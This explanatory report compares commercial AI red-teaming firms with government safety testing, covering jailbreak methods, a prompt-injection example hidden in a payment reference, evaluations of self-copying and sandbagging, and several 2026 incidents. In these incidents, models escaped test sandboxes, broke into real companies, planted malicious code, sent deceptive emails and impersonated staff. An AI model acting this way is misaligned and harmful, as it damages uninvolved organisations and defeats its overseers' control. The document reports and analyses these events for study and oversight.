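Enterprise and safety testers use much the same methods, and both automate the work. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI has also developed a statistical method for checking how reliable language models are as judges. Unreliable judges also cause the many false alarms in the bank's report. Companies as well as governments can use AISI's free tool, Inspect.

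The two kinds of testing also draw on similar expertise. OpenAI says the CAISI team that tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can act on a user's behalf, combined experts in cyber security and AI agents. They were looking for security vulnerabilities, as Mindgard's staff might. Mindgard is a security company, but its best-known finding about ChatGPT concerned violent and sexualised images, and it now advertises tests for safety weaknesses as well as security ones.

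Enterprise and safety testing can even cover the same subjects. The bank cares about fraud, cybercrime and leaks of sensitive information. AISI has developed a way to measure how much language models help with fraud and cybercrime, and it took part in an international exercise that tested agents for such leaks.

The best argument that the two kinds of testing are one craft concerns an agent's permissions. Suppose the bank's assistant can freeze only the card of the customer who is logged in. A fraudster who hides an instruction in a payment reference can't use the assistant to freeze 500 other cards. The limit also prevents the assistant from freezing them if the model decides to do so as a precaution, without any attacker. Because the limit doesn't depend on the reason for the action, an engineer who sets it for security also makes the system safer if the model misbehaves.

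The argument has two weaknesses. First, a limit works only as well as the software that enforces it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment, and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Second, permissions don't prevent harmful text, so an assistant with no tools can still give someone good advice on making a weapon.

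### What a firm's test leaves out

A firm's red-team tool records that the assistant gave a forbidden answer so that the bank can fix the problem, but the report does not usually assess how useful the answer would be. To learn whether a model makes dangerous work easier, AISI has to study people. In one comparison, non-experts wrote instructions for laboratory work on viruses, some using frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for the group with models, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. An attack success rate cannot measure this difference, because it counts a vague answer and an expert one equally once the judge has flagged them.

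An ordinary scan of the bank's assistant also doesn't test whether the model pursues goals of its own. AISI uses simplified tasks to test whether models could copy themselves onto other computers, and the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It also found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, which is known as sandbagging. These results show only what the models could do, and by late 2025 AISI had seen no evidence of models trying either without instructions.

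The bank's testers can mostly assume that the assistant will respond to their messages much as it would to a fraudster's. Testers looking for deception cannot assume this, because a deceptive model might behave well only while it is being watched. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that can learn this much about its surroundings may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

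The difference between enterprise testing and safety red-teaming matters less as firms give agents more to do. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. These were simulations, but a bank that used such a model to maintain its own software would want to know. The bank could add a simple test with no attacker, in which the agent does a few hundred ordinary tasks on a copy of the bank's systems and engineers check the logs for anything it had no reason to do. A company like Mindgard could sell this. The test would not show why the model misbehaved or whether it was concealing something, so the bank would still depend on AISI and the developer for that.

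### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

Irregular combines commercial and safety testing. It raised $80m in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, more than Mindgard has raised in total. It tests whether frontier models could carry out cyber attacks by putting a model in a simulated company network, giving it a target and recording how far it gets. In 2026 some of these simulations were mistakenly connected to the internet, and models used the connection to break into real organisations.

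Anthropic was the first developer to disclose such a breach, on 30 July. According to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August. A day later Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside company's online service. Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

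Google's case became public much later. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that on 18 September Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal story that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. One company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model got into the other two after searching the web. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google security executive Heather Adkins said Google had made sure the three companies knew and that its testing partner had changed its processes.

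According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended, and Gemini stopped each time it realised that the company was real. That is better than carrying on, as ETV Bharat says Claude did in Anthropic's case. But Gemini was already inside the companies' systems by then, so it is hard to see why the public had less reason to know.

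Irregular admitted making mistakes. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that the company normally has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations and report the results. It had chosen a fictional company name without noticing that a real website used it. Irregular also argues that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have easily broken into the website. That is a fair point about the models' skill, but it is less convincing about their conduct if Gemini stopped and Claude did not.

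Such incidents are rare but hard to avoid at this scale. Irregular says they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At half that rate, a series of 5,000 simulations would have about a 22% chance of at least one. The company says the dangerous runs are hard for monitoring software to detect, because models in these tests are supposed to behave like attackers.

Critics thought Irregular's explanation was inadequate. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the company gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the post contained "a lot of marketing spin" and that outsiders could not check any of it. The Record also says the post did not state whether Irregular had told the affected organisations, but the post does state this. Irregular's claim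 that it waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly is more doubtful. Google did not comment until September, although Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July.

None of the companies has publicly cited an official finding of fault. When The Record examined the legal questions in August, it was unclear whether any police force or regulator was investigating under computer misuse or data protection law. Google later said it had notified the authorities. Irregular bears most of the blame because it left the connection open, but the developers commissioned the tests and relied on its controls. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to the tests, and some did not notice until someone told them.

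Public testers have had similar trouble. The Record reported in August that during a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, put malicious code into a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. AISI had given the agents internet access so that the test would resemble a real attack. An AISI spokesperson said its investigation found that no harm had occurred. AISI published the number and nature of the incidents, named the models and promised an independent review, which is considerably more than Irregular did.

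AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three further incidents in October, in which agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI says they reached no private data.

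These incidents also matter to ordinary buyers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out, months later, whether a fault in the tester's set-up affected their tests. The bank could ask Mindgard to record the software version, settings and network connections of every run. If a test of the card-freezing tool later turned out to have reached the live system, the bank would know which customers to check.

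### What testers may publish and whom they tell

A paid tester usually needs the customer's permission to publish. Irregular says it timed its explanation out of respect for its customers' own disclosures. Mindgard does not name its customers in its case studies, but it could publish what it found in Cursor and Antigravity because their makers had not hired it. The public therefore hears more about products Mindgard chose to attack than about those it is paid to test, and cannot tell from the published flaws which group is safer.

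Non-profit testers accept restrictions too. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine one of OpenAI's internal safety systems. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the two groups could not independently disclose what it removed. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

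AISI is publicly funded and has no shareholders or paying customers to please, but it isn't fully independent of the companies it tests because it needs them to give it access. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, so either company could respond to an embarrassing publication by sharing less next time.

Testing arrangements also differ in whether findings reach someone who can fix the underlying model. AISI reports its findings directly to the developer. OpenAI says it changed its method after outside experts reviewed its safety work on the downloadable gpt-oss, and that it recorded which suggestions it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. These experts reviewed the method but did not run the tests themselves because, OpenAI says, few organisations outside the big AI laboratories have the equipment and expertise.

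Enterprise findings have no default route to the model's developer. Suppose Mindgard discovers that a particular wording gets a bank's assistant to explain how to launder money. If the bank just adds a filter and files the report, other firms that rent the same model remain exposed. In Gray Swan's experiments, many successful attacks also worked on other models, so the wording could be useful to criminals well beyond one bank. A contract could let the tester report such flaws to the model's developer after removing anything about the bank. The developer would need a channel for receiving the report, and more than a third of the AI sellers that Piao and colleagues examined had none. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have published work on adapting the disclosure of software flaws to AI safeguards, which could help.

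### Competition for researchers

Commercial testing could draw researchers away from work for the public, because enterprise buyers pay only for some subjects. A bank will pay to learn whether strangers can read its customers' balances, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether a future model would conceal its abilities, since it could do nothing with the answer. Money from investors may also outweigh public funding. AISI's Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, had £27m in total for 60 projects in February 2026. Mindgard raised £22.2m in a single round six months later.

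Enterprise testing and safety red-teaming could compete directly at Lancaster. If Garraghan was right that Mindgard would own the intellectual property of 18 more doctoral researchers, the company has an interest in what those students choose to study. A student might still be able to study deception in frontier models, but an attack on commercial guardrails would be worth more to the company.

Commercial companies pay people to learn skills that public testers need. Someone who has spent two years getting past guardrails for Mindgard would be useful to AISI's red team. Irregular's joint study with AISI shows that companies and public testers can learn from each other, and Irregular's staff gain experience inside AI laboratories that few universities could offer. This training is less relevant to testing for biological risks, which requires scientists, or for deception, which requires different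 experiments.

Some people do choose the public sector over industry. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the AISI red team described by The New York Times, took that job over one at a technology company in San Francisco. But one case is too little to show whether firms like Mindgard mainly compete with AISI for staff or train its future recruits. That would require figures on where AI security researchers go after their doctorates and how many later move between companies and public bodies.
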